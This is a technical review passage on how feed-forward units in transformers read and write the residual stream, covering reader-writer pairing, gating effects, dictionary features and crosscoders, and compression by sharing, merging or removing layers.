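The team trained plain GELU models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters on educational web text. The largest has 24 layers, a residual stream of 1,024 numbers and 4,096 hidden units per layer. They trained it with three random seeds.

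#### The re-pairing test

Before interpreting the sign of m, Oh and colleagues checked whether training has any influence on which reader goes with which writer. They kept all the readers and writers of a layer but shuffled the writers among the readers 999 times. For each shuffle they computed the symmetry score

C(J) = ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ / ‖J‖²

where ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The score is 1 if J equals its own transpose and −1 if J equals minus its transpose. For a single unit, it is the squared cosine between reader and writer, so it is high when the two lie along the same axis, whichever way they point. All 999 shuffles have the same writers, and therefore the same u₁ and the same output alignment as the trained model.

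Every trained model scored higher than all of its shuffles, while untrained models scored within the shuffled range. In the 124-million-parameter models, shuffling writers only among units with similar reader activity and writer length preserved 99% of the gap, so the result doesn't come from strong readers being paired with long writers.

In the middle layers of the 405-million-parameter model, about a third of the symmetry comes from units whose output directions lie along their own input directions. The rest comes from pairs of units that each read what the other writes.

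#### The sign of the pairing

Half of the units are opposed at the start of training, as expected by chance. In the trained 405-million-parameter models, 83.2% are opposed. The share is 98.5% in each layer's core, the 16 units with the largest pairing coordinates in absolute value. The 83.2% figure comes from averaging readers over only eight token positions, which is too few to determine the sign for weakly coupled units. With 4,096 positions, the share is about 95%.

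The opposition forms early in training. The opposed share was 56% after 100 of 15,470 steps and 97% after 1,000. It also depends on word order, because models trained on randomly ordered tokens do not develop strongly opposed cores. In an eight-layer model, Oh and colleagues cut the training text into chunks and shuffled their order. Chunks of two tokens gave a tenth of the normal core coupling, chunks of four gave more than half, and chunks of 32 restored it fully. Opposition must therefore reflect relations between nearby words, and word frequencies alone can't produce it.

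The effect on the model's predictions is harder to establish. Removing the part of each writer that lies along its reader, one layer at a time, raised the loss by 0.004 to 0.59 nats (the natural-log unit of prediction error). Removing a random part of the same size raised it by at most 0.01 nats. But most of the increase comes from one direction that the readers in a layer share, and about 60% of the damping along that direction remains when the reader-writer pairs are shuffled. That damping therefore comes largely from the readers and writers as groups rather than from how they are paired.

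Two other experiments suggest that the exact pairing matters less. In the 29-million-parameter models, the researchers compared shuffles that disturbed the weights, Jacobians and outputs equally. The shuffles that reduced symmetry more increased the loss by only an extra 0.004 to 0.009 nats. The researchers also shuffled the writers partway through training, and each writer partly adapted to its new reader when training resumed. The loss returned to within 0.004 nats of normal, except when the shuffle came latest in training. The writers reached cosines of only 0.2 to 0.6 with the writers that the same readers had in an undisturbed run, so a model can evidently reach nearly the same loss with a different pairing.

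A unit can also oppose a reader without opposing the correct next token. In one of the 405-million-parameter models, 373 of 381 opposed core units shortened the stream vector on average, yet 167 of them raised the correct next token's logit relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

Reversing the 16 most opposed writers in every layer shifted predictions towards common words, so these units normally make common words less likely. Dominant output directions often seem to promote such words, as discussed in the previous section. If both effects lie along the same axis, neighbouring layers could have a high output alignment while partly cancelling each other's effects. This is a hypothesis, because the reversal doesn't show how much these units write along u₁.

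### How far a contribution travels

To find out where the contributions go, Oh and colleagues classified all 294,912 hidden units of the three 405-million-parameter models. They used each unit's strongest activations and measured its effects on its own reader, on the readers of later layers and on the next-token logits.

| Main effect of the unit | Share of units |
|---|---|
| Changes the input to later readers, with little direct effect on the logits | about 71% |
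| Moves the logits directly | about 8% |
| Moves the logits slightly | about 10% |
| Handles a fixed subject, such as numbers, dates or citations | about 8% |
| Unclear | about 3% |

A unit counts as moving the logits directly if it changes them by at least a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits. Five in six of these units are in the last quarter of the layers. For most of the network, projecting a unit's output direction onto the vocabulary therefore describes a direct effect that the unit barely has.

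The exact shares depend on the method. Language models assigned the units to categories, and a second, stronger model chose the same broad category 92% of the time. Lowering the cut-off from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the share of units above it from 10.6% to 16.8%. The direct effects also occur only rarely. Of the units that move the logits strongly, only 1% still do so at their median activation.

#### Fading with depth

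The same study tested how well a unit's contribution persists in later layers. The researchers raised and lowered the unit's activation by half and measured how the inputs to later units changed. They compared these changes with those expected if the skip connections simply carried the contribution forward.

In the next layer, the two pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99. The contribution had about three fifths of its predicted size four layers on, and about one fifth twelve layers on. These figures fit a steady loss of about 12% per layer, which leaves 0.6 of the predicted size after four layers and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.22, after twelve. The contribution kept its direction as it shrank.

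Later layers in this model thus gradually cancel the typical contribution as it is carried forward. If they usually strengthened what they received, the contribution would be larger than predicted. The measurement includes every path through the attention and feed-forward sublayers in between, so it doesn't show which sublayers do the cancelling.

A contribution can persist over a dozen layers without a persistent u₁, because the skip connections keep a fifth of it in the residual stream even if no later layer writes along the same direction.

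#### A carried direction as a reference point

Some of what layers carry forward is nearly constant but can still be useful. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) examines the average direction of the normalised stream over a large body of text. Hidden units use this direction as the reference for their activation thresholds. In Microsoft's Phi-2, the median unit was active on 7.6% of tokens, compared with 48% in an untrained model. The effect depends on the direction of the average rather than its length.

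This suggests a possible function for a shared output direction that carries no information about the text. If several layers write the same constant along it, that constant may keep later units switched off until something specific activates them. The direction that Oh and colleagues found to be common to a layer's readers could be related, since in both results a whole population of readers is coupled to one direction.

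#### When the sign depends on the rest of the model

What a unit writes can work against an answer in the intact model but support it after an intervention. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows this in Gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned Google model, by suppressing two units in layers 28 and 33 that are central to the model's true-or-false verdicts. A unit in layer 27 had a contribution score of −2.9 in the intact model, and its score rose to more than +4 as the suppression became stronger.

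The layer 27 unit comes before both suppressed units, so within a single pass, suppressing them can change only what later layers do with its output. Removing a component and observing the model's output is therefore a poor way to tell whether two layers normally strengthen or cancel each other, unless the experiment also varies the size of the intervention.

### Released models and the effect of gates

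The re-pairing result also holds in released models. Oh and colleagues tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and every layer of every final model had a higher symmetry score than the average shuffle. Five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small also developed opposed cores. In OLMo-1B, which has gated sublayers, 243 of 256 core units are opposed, and the other 13 are all in the last layer.

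The classification of hidden units and the rate of fading come only from the 405-million-parameter models. In those models, seven in ten units act mainly through later layers, but it is unknown whether the same is true of much larger models.

Gates make the sign difficult to read from the weights. With k for the unit's row of W_up, a SwiGLU unit adds

SiLU(g) · (k·x) · w

to the stream, where x is the normalised input and g is the input to the gate. SiLU is slightly negative when g is negative, with a minimum of about −0.28. Suppose k and w point the same way, so that the unit looks amplifying. If its gate has the value −0.2 and k·x is 2, the unit adds −0.4w and opposes what it read.

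This happens often enough to reverse the result in some layers. In the first layer of OLMo-1B, the weights alone suggest that one unit in 200 is opposed, but the effective readers indicate that 199 in 200 are. When Oh and colleagues left out the contributions from tokens with negative gates, the two methods agreed on the sign for 90% to 92% of units in every gated model they tested.

#### Strengthening in early layers, weakening in late ones

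Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, computed the cosine between each unit's output weight vector and its row of W_up in 12 gated models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The median was positive in the early and middle layers of all 12 models and negative in the last layers.

In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the units write along a direction they also read, meaning that the two directions have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5. The share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. In most of these units, the output direction is similar to the unit's row of W_up, while the gate reads a different direction. The gate therefore controls when the unit strengthens the direction it reads through W_up.

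One unit in OLMo-7B activates when the residual stream already predicts the word "review", and strengthens that prediction by adding more of it. A unit in the last layer usually weakens the prediction of "again" by removing part of it. But when "again" is a plausible next word and only weakly present in the stream, the unit's gate is slightly negative, and the unit strengthens the prediction instead.

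Few units copy exactly what they read, because the cosine between a unit's read and write directions is rarely close to 1. Even at a cosine of 0.8, 36% of the output vector's squared length is perpendicular to the read direction. Gerstner and Schütze, who measured these cosines, suggest that many early units add related information, as when a representation of Ireland gains a component for Dublin. A single write can therefore both strengthen a feature and turn it into another one.

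These results can be consistent with the opposed units in the early layers of OLMo-1B, although the two seem to conflict. A unit can strengthen a feature on the few tokens where its gate is wide open and weakly oppose it on the many tokens where the gate is nearly closed. The weights show the first behaviour, and an average over ordinary text may show the second. Measuring the effective readers of Llama and Gemma separately for open and closed gates would show how general this explanation is.

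Older models without gates also have a different depth pattern. Gerstner and Schütze report that earlier work on GPT-2 found the units that weaken their input mostly in early layers. Results about strengthening and cancelling in GELU models therefore may not hold in SwiGLU models, or vice versa, even where both have high output alignment.

Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze returned to the subject in *Weakening neurons* (2026), where they credit these units with an "outsize influence". According to Oh and colleagues, the method removes the effect of the gate's sign and compares each unit with mismatched readers and writers, which gives a chance level that a fixed threshold of 0.5 lacks. It also identifies the same reversal on individual tokens when the gate is negative.

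### Which earlier units activate a later one

Reader-writer coupling describes what a unit does to its own input. Comparing the unit's reader with the writers of all earlier layers can show where that input came from.

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, start from the fact that the stream is a sum. The input to a hidden unit is therefore also a sum, with one term for each earlier hidden unit, each attention output dimension, the embeddings and the biases. They score the influence of an earlier component s on a later unit i as

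(rᵢ · wₛ)² · Var(cₛ)

where rᵢ is the later unit's reader taken from the weights, wₛ is the earlier component's writer, and cₛ is its activation after normalisation. A component matters if its writer lies along the later reader and its activation varies from token to token. A constant contribution gets a score of zero, however large it is.

The researchers tested the scores in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B by keeping the highest-scoring components for each unit and replacing the rest with their average values. With the top 5% of components kept, the changed inputs still separated active from inactive tokens with an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). Keeping a random 25% gave an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86.

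In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a hidden unit can receive input from about 43,000 earlier hidden units and attention dimensions, so 5% is still more than 2,000. Fewer matter for any one token, because most hidden units are inactive at a given moment. Restricting the earlier hidden units to the most active 5% of activations barely changed the results.

Applying the selection in every layer at once is a harder test, because errors accumulate. In the two smaller GPT-2 models, choosing components separately for each later unit worked better than keeping the most variable ones until the share of components kept fell to between 10% and 5%. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the advantage began to disappear between 25% and 15%. Gating makes the test more demanding, because each gated unit has two input weight vectors and the intervention changes the inputs to both.

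Knittel and Pfister also found that the layers just before a unit usually supply a disproportionate share of its important inputs. Output alignment doesn't measure this form of similarity between neighbours, because a later reader may respond to a few specific writers in the previous layer, none of them close to that layer's u₁. In GPT-2 Small, Large and XL, the match between reader and writer was nearly enough to identify the important components without activation data.

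The method can show that a small set of inputs is enough to reproduce a unit's activation, but not that each input is necessary. The squares in the formula also remove the sign, so the score doesn't distinguish earlier units that activate a later unit from those that suppress it.

Attention heads may depend on a broader set of earlier units. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses weights to identify the hidden units that write most strongly into GPT-2's induction heads, which help the model continue a sequence it has already seen. Replacing the top 100 units with their average activations removed less than 1% of the benefit the model gets from repetition. Replacing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all hidden units, removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for matched random sets.

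#### Making one layer activate another

An intervention can confirm that a later unit reads a direction and turns it into another one. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes an experiment that added the direction of one layer-10 unit's reader to the stream at layer 8 of a GELU model. The unit's activation rose by 24.1 standard deviations, and the word "around", which the unit's writer promotes, moved from rank 1,116 to rank 32 in the model's predictions.

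With that unit switched off, the same addition moved the word only from rank 981 to 869. About 90% of the effect had passed through the unit, and the average over twelve units was 86%. The addition at layer 8 therefore promoted the word mainly because layer 10 converted it into something else.

This shows that the route exists, though natural text would rarely activate a unit so strongly. It also shows that output alignment reveals little about conversion, which depends on how well the direction written at layer 8 matches the input weights of a unit in layer 10, whose output weights can point in any direction.

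### Following features with learned dictionaries

Hidden units and singular vectors both come directly from the weights, and a feature need not coincide with either. A sparse autoencoder learns a separate set of directions, often called a dictionary. For a stream vector h it computes

f = ReLU(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·f + c

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature. The matching row of the encoder E determines when the feature is active, and the matching column of the decoder D is its direction in the stream. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of f at zero.

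With one dictionary per layer, researchers can look for the same feature in two layers by taking the cosine between decoder columns. Because the feature activations f are never negative, a decoder column has a definite sign, unlike a singular vector. If a feature of layer 10's output has direction p, and a feature of layer 11's output that is active on the same tokens has direction −p, layer 11 is cancelling what layer 10 wrote along p.

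*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to link the feature dictionaries of different layers. One pairs the most similar features of two layers, which suits features that persist. The other multiplies the decoder of an earlier layer by the encoder of a later one to show which later features an earlier feature would activate. This method also suits features that later layers convert. The paper draws on work from 2024 that found that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged between layers.

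That finding is weak evidence of shared output directions, because skip connections carry features from layer to layer even if no later layer writes them again. Testing whether layers write the same feature again requires dictionaries that describe each sublayer's output before the model adds it to the residual stream.

#### Do matched features mean the same thing?

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares automatically generated descriptions of features matched between layers 5 and 6. The descriptions had an average similarity of 0.682 for the pairs with the strongest geometric match and 0.157 for those with the weakest. So a strong match in direction is good evidence of a match in meaning, at least between adjacent layers.

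The best matches were overwhelmingly features for a single token, such as the names "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". The current token's identity enters the residual stream with its embedding, before any layer writes to it. These features may therefore persist mainly because the model carries them forward, and they provide little evidence of whether layers 5 and 6 both write them.

As in other best-match comparisons, choosing the closest of many directions raises the cosine similarity expected by chance. With 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best match has a cosine of about 0.065.

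A high cosine between two features doesn't guarantee that they affect the model in the same way either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether removing each feature of a matched pair changes the model's output in the same way. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. These pairs came from dictionaries trained with different random seeds, not from different layers. Comparisons between layers need the same test, because a later layer's output passes through fewer layers that could alter its effect.

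#### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several layers at once. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in 2024. The model has an encoder Eₗ and a decoder Dₗ for each layer l, but only one set of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗ·hₗ + b)

ĥₗ = Dₗ·f + cₗ

Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a penalty on each feature's strength times the total length of its decoder columns. Every feature therefore has a separate output direction in each layer, and its decoder column is short in layers where the feature is absent.

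In the simplest case, these columns reveal the first three processes. Suppose a feature has the following directions in the stream:

| After layer | Feature's direction | Change from the layer before |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4p | |
| 11 | 4p | none: carried forward |
| 12 | 7p | +3p: strengthened |
| 13 | p | −6p: mostly cancelled |

The changes combine what attention and the feed-forward sublayer wrote. A crosscoder trained only on feed-forward outputs would give the feed-forward part directly. If attention wrote nothing, its columns would be near zero for layer 11, 3p for layer 12 and −6p for layer 13.

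Conversion is harder to recognise. If layer 12 writes "Dublin" along q whenever "Ireland" is present along p, the two always occur together, so the crosscoder can describe them as one feature whose direction changes from 4p to 4p + 3q. Another crosscoder might learn two features. A rotating decoder column may therefore mean that the model stores the same feature differently at different depths, or that one feature has produced another. An intervention can help, because if editing p at layer 11 changes what layer 12 writes along q, layer 12 depends on p.

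### A joint test of dictionary features and singular vectors

Singular vectors show which directions the weights amplify most, but they don't give those directions a sign or a meaning. Dictionary features have signs and can have readable meanings, but different training runs may split them differently. Using both on Llama-3.1-8B, whose output alignment is 0.70, could show whether that alignment corresponds to features that several layers share.

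The test would begin with a crosscoder trained on the outputs of all 32 feed-forward sublayers, taken before the residual addition. For each layer l, let uₗ be the dominant output direction of W_down, with signs chosen so that neighbouring layers have positive dot products. The amount the layer writes along uₗ is then

uₗ · (W_down · a) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ · (uₗ · dᵢₗ) + constant

where dᵢₗ is feature i's decoder column in layer l. This splits the output along uₗ into contributions from individual features. The results for two neighbouring layers would separate several explanations of their alignment:

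| Features that account for most of the variation along u₁ | Explanation |
|---|---|
| the same few in both layers, with the same signs | the layers write a shared feature in the same direction |
| the same few in both layers, with opposite signs | one layer cancels part of what the other writes |
| different ones in each layer | the layers share an axis but not a feature |
| very many, each with a small part | u₁ summarises a broad population |
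| almost none, with a large constant | u₁ carries a general push |

Because u₁ may be barely stronger than u₂, the test should also use larger subspaces. For a feature with decoder column d and a layer with top k output directions Uₖ, ‖Uₖᵀd‖²/‖d‖² is the fraction of d's squared length that lies in the span of those directions. Its chance level is k divided by the model dimension, as for subspace overlap. A shared feature could score highly in both layers even if it aligned poorly with u₁ in each.

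These correlations could arise because both layers respond to the same text, so they would not show whether the later layer responds to the earlier one. One test would be to remove the earlier layer's positive contribution along the shared direction p, keep the attention outputs fixed, and recompute the later layer's update. If the later layer then writes less along p, it had been strengthening the contribution. If it writes more, it had been opposing the contribution. No change would mean that the two layers write along p independently. If the later layer converts the contribution into other features, those features would change, and their directions could be compared with the layer's weaker singular vectors.

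Researchers should vary how much they remove, since a large removal can change how later layers use other contributions. Removing equally large contributions along random directions would give a baseline, and repeating the analysis with a second crosscoder trained from a different random seed would show whether the features depend on the seed.

The hidden units should serve as another baseline for the crosscoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many features of transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate a feed-forward sublayer, are "neurons in disguise". If a few hidden units explain the output along u₁ as well as the crosscoder's features do, the learned dictionary adds little, and the readers and writers in the weights are enough to study what neighbouring layers share.

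## Averaging, sharing and removing layers

If two layers stored the same thing, one copy would be enough. Engineers test this indirectly when they compress a model by averaging neighbouring layers, making several layers share stored directions, or deleting layers. If the compressed model still performs well, that is only weak evidence of duplicated storage, because layers with the same dominant output direction can have different functions, and a model may work without a layer for other reasons.

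### The same u₁ in different functions

Take three output matrices, each with a three-dimensional stream and two hidden units:

| Matrix | Writer of unit 1 | Writer of unit 2 | Output when only unit 2 is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| B | (5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
| C | (0, 3, 0) | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |

All three have singular values 5 and 3 and the same u₁, (1, 0, 0), which accounts for 74% of the squared strength. The output alignment between any two is 1, but their outputs are at right angles to one another when only unit 2 is active.

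A and B differ in their second output direction. A and C have the same output directions, but different hidden units produce them. If the readers of C's units are also swapped, C is the same sublayer as A with its units renumbered. Otherwise, A and C compute different functions.

Averaging A and B preserves the first writer but shortens the second from 3 to 2.1 in length. Averaging A and C gives both units the same writer, (2.5, 1.5, 0), so the output direction can no longer vary with the input.

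### Averaging adjacent matrices

Jeong and colleagues took three of their 16-layer MNIST networks, replaced the matrices in each pair of layers (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) with the pair's mean, and measured accuracy without retraining.

| Activation | Input-side alignment | Output-side alignment | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.96 | 0.94 | 97.6% | 91.9% |
| Tanh | 0.86 | 0.05 | 96.3% | 77.1% |
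| LeakyReLU(0.7) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 96.4% | 66.0% |

Accuracy fell by 0.06, 0.19 and 0.30. These losses follow the order of input-side alignment but not output-side alignment, since the Tanh network lost less accuracy than the LeakyReLU network despite its lower output-side alignment. With only three networks, any given ranking would match the order of the losses by chance one time in six.

The activation functions could also explain the result without alignment. In these networks, ReLU discards nearly all of its input and most Tanh outputs are close to -1 or 1, so both suppress much of the error that averaging introduces. LeakyReLU(0.7) leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative values by 0.7, so most of the error reaches the stream.

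The probe used one seed per network, and it did not average distant layers for comparison. These networks also have no separate output matrices, so the experiment does not test matrices like W_down. Jeong and colleagues present the experiment as a first probe and leave open whether alignment makes layers easier to share or remove.

### Basis Sharing

Layers can also share directions while keeping their own instructions for combining them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Basis Sharing*, compress language models this way:

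1. Run 256 text samples through the model and record the inputs to each matrix. Scale the matrices so that errors count more along directions that the inputs use heavily.
2. Stack the scaled matrices of a group of neighbouring layers into one large matrix.
3. Apply SVD and keep the k strongest components.
4. Store the k shared directions once, and store separate coefficients for each layer. The coefficients rebuild an approximation of that layer's matrix.

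If n layers share a basis and the compressed matrices take up a fraction x of their original size, the number of directions is

k = x·n·d·m / (d + n·m)

For W_gate in LLaMA-7B, d is 4,096 and m is 11,008. Keeping 80% of the parameters allows 2,388 directions if each layer has its own basis and 2,763 if two layers share one.

#### Which side the layers share

How the matrices are stacked determines whether they share output or input directions. Placing them side by side, as [W₁ W₂], combines their columns and gives a common set of output directions, while placing one on top of the other combines their rows and gives a common set of input directions.

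When matrices A and C are placed side by side, the best single output direction is (1, 0, 0), which captures 74% of their combined squared strength. When one is stacked on top of the other, no single input direction captures more than 50%, because A responds most strongly to unit 1 and C to unit 2.

Basis Sharing stacks matrices from different layers so that they share input directions. The paper calls this horizontal stacking because it writes each matrix with inputs as rows. The input directions of the query, key, value, W_gate and W_up matrices lie in the residual stream, so layers can share them meaningfully. Wang and colleagues share input directions across layers for these five matrix types, and compress W_down and the attention output matrix separately in each layer.

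Stacking W_down matrices this way would share patterns over hidden units, which don't correspond between layers. It would therefore be a poor test of whether layers write in the same directions, and Basis Sharing doesn't answer that question.

#### How much the layers have in common

The table shows LLaMA-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for different group sizes. The uncompressed model scores 5.68. The last column shows the perplexity after a brief round of LoRA fine-tuning.

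| Layers sharing a basis | 20% compression | 50% compression | 50%, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharing) | 7.94 | 23.97 | 13.26 |
| 2 | 7.74 | 19.99 | 10.56 |
| 5 | 7.62 | 24.45 | 10.14 |
| 16 | 7.95 | 49.11 | 11.20 |
| 32 | 7.94 | 85.24 | 11.64 |

Storing a basis only once saves space even when the layers have nothing in common, so the small gain at 20% compression is not evidence that the layers are similar. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, two unrelated random matrices the size of W_gate would lose about 18.1% of their squared strength with separate bases and 17.5% with a shared one.

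The gain at 50% compression is more informative, because random matrices would do slightly worse with a shared basis, losing 39.7% instead of 38.4%, whereas sharing between two layers lowered LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 23.97 to 19.99. Neighbouring layers therefore seem to share some input structure. Some of it may come from the scaling step, which emphasises the same directions in both layers because skip connections give them similar inputs.

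The poor results for large groups are harder to interpret. They fit Min and Wang's finding that distant layers have less similar weights, but random matrices would also do worse in large groups at this level of compression. Comparing adjacent pairs with distant pairs would avoid this problem.

Layers that share a basis can still perform different computations. As *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) points out, the model stores the basis once but applies it separately in every layer. *CoSpaDi* (2025) gives each column of a matrix its own small selection from a shared dictionary, so layers can use different parts of the same dictionary. With the same groups of layers in LLaMA-2-7B, it substantially outperformed Basis Sharing at 20% to 40% compression.

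### Sharing directions among feed-forward sublayers

Üyük, Lasby and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-grained Parameter Sharing via Sparse Tensor Decomposition*, share a basis only among feed-forward sublayers. Their method, FiPS, transposes the output matrices so that each neuron's input and output weight vectors are both columns of length d, then places all the matrices side by side and finds one set of residual-stream directions for them. Each layer has its own coefficients, most of which are zero.

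Of the four ways they tried of stacking the matrices of two sublayers from DeiT-B, a 12-layer image transformer, this arrangement gave the lowest reconstruction error, particularly when the coefficients were very sparse. They also tried sharing a basis between every pair of sublayers, and adjacent pairs had the smallest increase in error. This agrees with the similarity between neighbouring layers' weights, but it doesn't isolate output directions, because a shared basis could work well if the layers read along similar directions, write along similar directions, or read what other layers write.

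FiPS can also work when the layers don't share a small set of directions. In DeiT-B, groups of four layers worked best. If such a group keeps half its parameters and three quarters of its coefficients are zero, the formula for the basis size gives 1,365 directions in a stream of 768 dimensions. A set this large can span the whole stream, so any layer could use it. The savings then come from sparse coefficients and from storing the directions once.

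For language models, Üyük and colleagues report the following perplexities on WikiText-2 at 20% compression:

| Model | Original | FiPS | Best SVD-based alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 6.06 | 7.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.14 | 6.88 | 8.01 |

SVD-LLM V2, the alternative in the last column, does not share directions between layers. FiPS does, but it also adjusts the basis and coefficients over 40 passes through a small set of text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of FiPS's advantage comes from sharing.

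### Merging whole feed-forward sublayers

A stricter test is to give several layers exactly the same feed-forward weights. Verma, Murray and Duh (2025) do this for a run of adjacent layers in *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*. They first reorder the hidden units so that units with correlated activity line up across layers, which avoids the problem with averaging A and C. They then replace each layer's feed-forward weights with the average over the run and fine-tune the model.

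The output directions need no renumbering, since all layers write to the same stream. For GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, they report these perplexities on Wikipedia text after fine-tuning:

| Feed-forward sublayers removed | Units matched | Units not matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.16 | 16.16 |
| 12 | 17.27 | 17.39 |
| 18 | 18.66 | 19.01 |
| 35 | 21.31 | 23.02 |

In the last row, all 36 layers share one set of feed-forward weights. The loss is modest, but the model was fine-tuned for up to 100,000 steps of 2,048 tokens each, or about 200 million tokens. When Verma and colleagues merged randomly chosen runs of layers of the same length as in the second row, perplexity after fine-tuning was 17.1 to 18.3, in some cases no worse than for the run they had selected. Retraining can evidently make many different groups of layers work with shared weights, whether or not the layers were near-duplicates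 before.

*Block Recursive Transformers for Structured Parameter Sharing* (2026) traces the practice of training with shared weights from the start back to Universal Transformers and ALBERT, which reuse the same layer throughout the stack. Repeating one layer can work in these models, though it may limit what they can do at different depths. This doesn't show that layers trained with separate weights become copies of each other.

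Verma and colleagues also compared the sublayers' outputs using CKA. In all three models they tested, some groups of feed-forward sublayers had very similar outputs, while the outputs of attention sublayers were mostly dissimilar. One of these models was a 12-layer image transformer with the same design and training data as the ViT-Base/16 that Jeong and colleagues analysed. But in the weights of ViT-Base/16, output alignment is higher for the attention sublayers than for the feed-forward sublayers.

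The two measures therefore rank the sublayers in opposite orders, which is possible because CKA doesn't depend on the directions in which layers write. Similar activity may make feed-forward sublayers easier to merge, but output alignment doesn't measure that similarity.

### Removing layers

Deleting layers can also do little harm. According to Jeong and colleagues, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) could remove up to half of a language model's layers with minimal loss of performance in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) cut parameters and computation by about 25% while keeping up to about 90% of performance.

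Men and colleagues choose layers by their Block Influence, which *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) gives as

BI = 1 − average of cos(h before the layer, h after the layer)

taken over many tokens. A low score means that the layer hardly changes the direction of the stream. It doesn't mean that another layer does the same thing.

Suppose the stream is (10, 0, 0), and layers 10 and 11 each add (0, 5, 0). Layer 12 then adds (0, 0, 1), which no other layer provides. Layer 11 has a Block Influence of 0.051 and layer 12 has 0.0025. Removing the lowest-scoring layers first would remove layer 12 before layer 11, although layer 11 repeats what layer 10 adds.

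Small updates may also help explain where removable layers tend to be. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) notes that studies of language models often find the most redundancy in middle and late layers. In models that normalise only the sublayer's input, the residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth, so an update of a given length changes its direction less in later layers.

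The same paper describes recent work on Llama and Qwen models in which the calibration objective, the goal used to judge which layers matter, substantially affected which layers appeared redundant. Because the weights, and therefore the output alignment, are the same whatever the objective, alignment alone can't explain which layers a model can do without.

Replacing a layer with a copy of its neighbour would help distinguish layers that duplicate their neighbours from layers that do little. If layer 11 duplicates layer 10 and the model needs both updates, deleting layer 11 should hurt performance, but replacing its weights with layer 10's should not. If layer 11 adds very little, deleting it should be harmless, while a copy of layer 10 might add something unwanted. Swapping only the feed-forward sublayers would exclude attention from the comparison, and repeating the test with distant layers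 would show whether neighbours are better substitutes.
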